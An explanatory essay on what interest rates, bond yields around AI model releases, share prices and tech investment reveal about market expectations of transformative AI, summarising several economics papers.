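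Policymakers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, expects it to raise the natural rate of interest by increasing investment and expected wages. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's current chair, thinks AI will hold down prices, which would let the Fed keep interest rates lower for some time.

In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tried to separate these explanations by looking at when rates moved. They collected 52 dates with news about government budgets and 26 dates on which AI companies released major models, and added up the changes in four estimates of the natural rate over the three days around each date. Budget news accounted for about a fifth of the rise. Around AI releases, the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. Federal Reserve meetings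 did not explain the rise either, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle.

This is fairly good evidence that AI releases did not directly cause the increase, most of which happened between 2021 and 2023, partly before ChatGPT existed. It is weaker evidence about AI as a whole, because investors also learn about AI from reports of data center spending, from research papers and from using the models, mostly on other days.

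Many people in the technology industry now expect faster growth, but that expectation has not shown up in interest rates in the bond market. Basil Halperin, who co-wrote the original post, was still discussing why in an interview recorded in March 2026, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

### What happens when companies release new models

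If AI progress made investors expect faster growth, long-term interest rates should rise when a company releases an impressive model. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that they fell. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on US government bonds fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks later. Yields on inflation-linked bonds followed the same pattern, so lower expected inflation cannot be the whole explanation.

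To check whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured the changes around those. If releases had no effect, a drop as large as the one they found in the 15 trading days before and after a release would occur about 4 percent of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds they tested. Over 30 trading days on each side, the figure was 13 percent, which is not convincing by itself.

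They then divided the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The typical forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13 others. Yields fell clearly around the first group and showed no clear change around the second. This makes coincidence less likely, since random events would be unlikely to line up with the forecasts.

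There are reasons for caution. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 days before a release, perhaps because outsiders had early access to the models, but perhaps for unrelated reasons. Christensen and Rudebusch also corrected one of the release dates by seven weeks, though Andrews and Farboodi's results stayed similar when they dropped any single release. In the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, which covered 2023 and 2024, yields moved in the same direction around releases more often than usual, but not by unusually large amounts. They had expected the reverse, because surprising news should cause large movements, both up and down.

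The meaning of the fall is even less certain. In a simple model with a curvature of 2, the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of doom or bliss by 0.098 points. If the effects of all 30 releases add up, the totals are 1.47 and 2.93 points, which are hard to believe. Investors must have put the probability of doom or bliss at 2.93 percent or more in late 2022 for it to fall that far. By the approximate rule, that belief alone would have added almost 3 points to the real interest rate, which was only 1.6 percent.

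Investors may instead have expected AI to enrich people who save a large share of their income, which would increase the supply of savings and lower rates. Or they may have expected AI to make the US government a safer borrower. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, use official budget rules to show how. If productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower than expected over the next decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but spend only $43 billion less on programs such as Social Security. Faster growth would have the opposite effect, and they estimate that an extra 0.1 points a year would raise the value of existing US debt by $1.3 trillion. If this were the main reason yields fell, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern of that kind.

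Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their developers can run and modify, but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. This might mean investors care about who will receive the gains from AI as well as how large they will be.

Together, these studies suggest that bond investors pay attention to AI, but do not show what those investors expect. The same fall in yields could reflect less hope for growth, less fear of extinction, more fear of losing wages, or more confidence in the government's finances.

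### Why high share prices prove little

People often cite the high value of companies such as Nvidia, which makes AI chips, as a sign that investors expect AGI. A share's value depends on the company's future profits and on the discount rate, the return investors require for waiting and taking risk. AGI could raise profits, which would increase the share's value, but it could also raise the discount rate, which would reduce it.

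Suppose dividends grow forever at the same rate as the economy, and the approximate rule sets the discount rate. A share is then worth this year's dividend divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate.

| | Value with 2 percent growth | Value with 30 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of 1 | 100 times the dividend | 100 times the dividend |
| Curvature of 2 | 33 times the dividend | 3 times the dividend |

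With a curvature of 1, faster growth raises profits and the discount rate equally, so share prices don't change. With a curvature of 2, the average share loses about 90 percent of its value because investors would rather spend their money now. With a curvature below 1, share prices rise. Chow and colleagues report that economists disagree about the right curvature, and that one estimate from mortgage choices implies it is about 10.

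Shareholders may also never receive the profits. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion without AGI and would be worth $10 trillion with it, if its owners could keep everything. Investors think AGI has a 30 percent chance of arriving, but they expect that if it does, taxes, expropriation or a catastrophe would on average cost the owners 90 percent of the company's value. The company is then worth $1 trillion to them with or without AGI, so its share price is the same as if they thought AGI had no chance of arriving.

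The companies that benefit from AI may not be on the stock market. When Chow and colleagues wrote their paper, for example, someone who expected OpenAI to build AGI could not buy its shares on a stock exchange. A company can also be worth a great deal because its AI does existing jobs slightly more cheaply, even if the economy barely grows faster. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change around model releases in Nvidia's shares or the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

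Companies' spending may be better evidence about AI than their share prices. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and were expected to invest about twice as much in 2026. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, their model implies that the firms expect high economic growth but are very uncertain about it. The firms have a lot of money at stake, so these expectations are probably sincere. However, each firm may also be spending to keep up with the others, and AI could be profitable without being AGI.

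Share prices also depend on how AI companies raise money. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker's sales rise by $10 billion, but no outside customer has paid for anything.

Arrangements like this can raise share prices without any new information about AI's future abilities. Heavy borrowing can also make prices fall. If lenders became nervous and AI companies could not renew their loans, the companies' shares might collapse even while their models kept improving at the same pace. Optimists who treat today's high prices as a forecast of AGI would then have to explain the collapse, and skeptics would be wrong to treat it as proof that AGI was far away.
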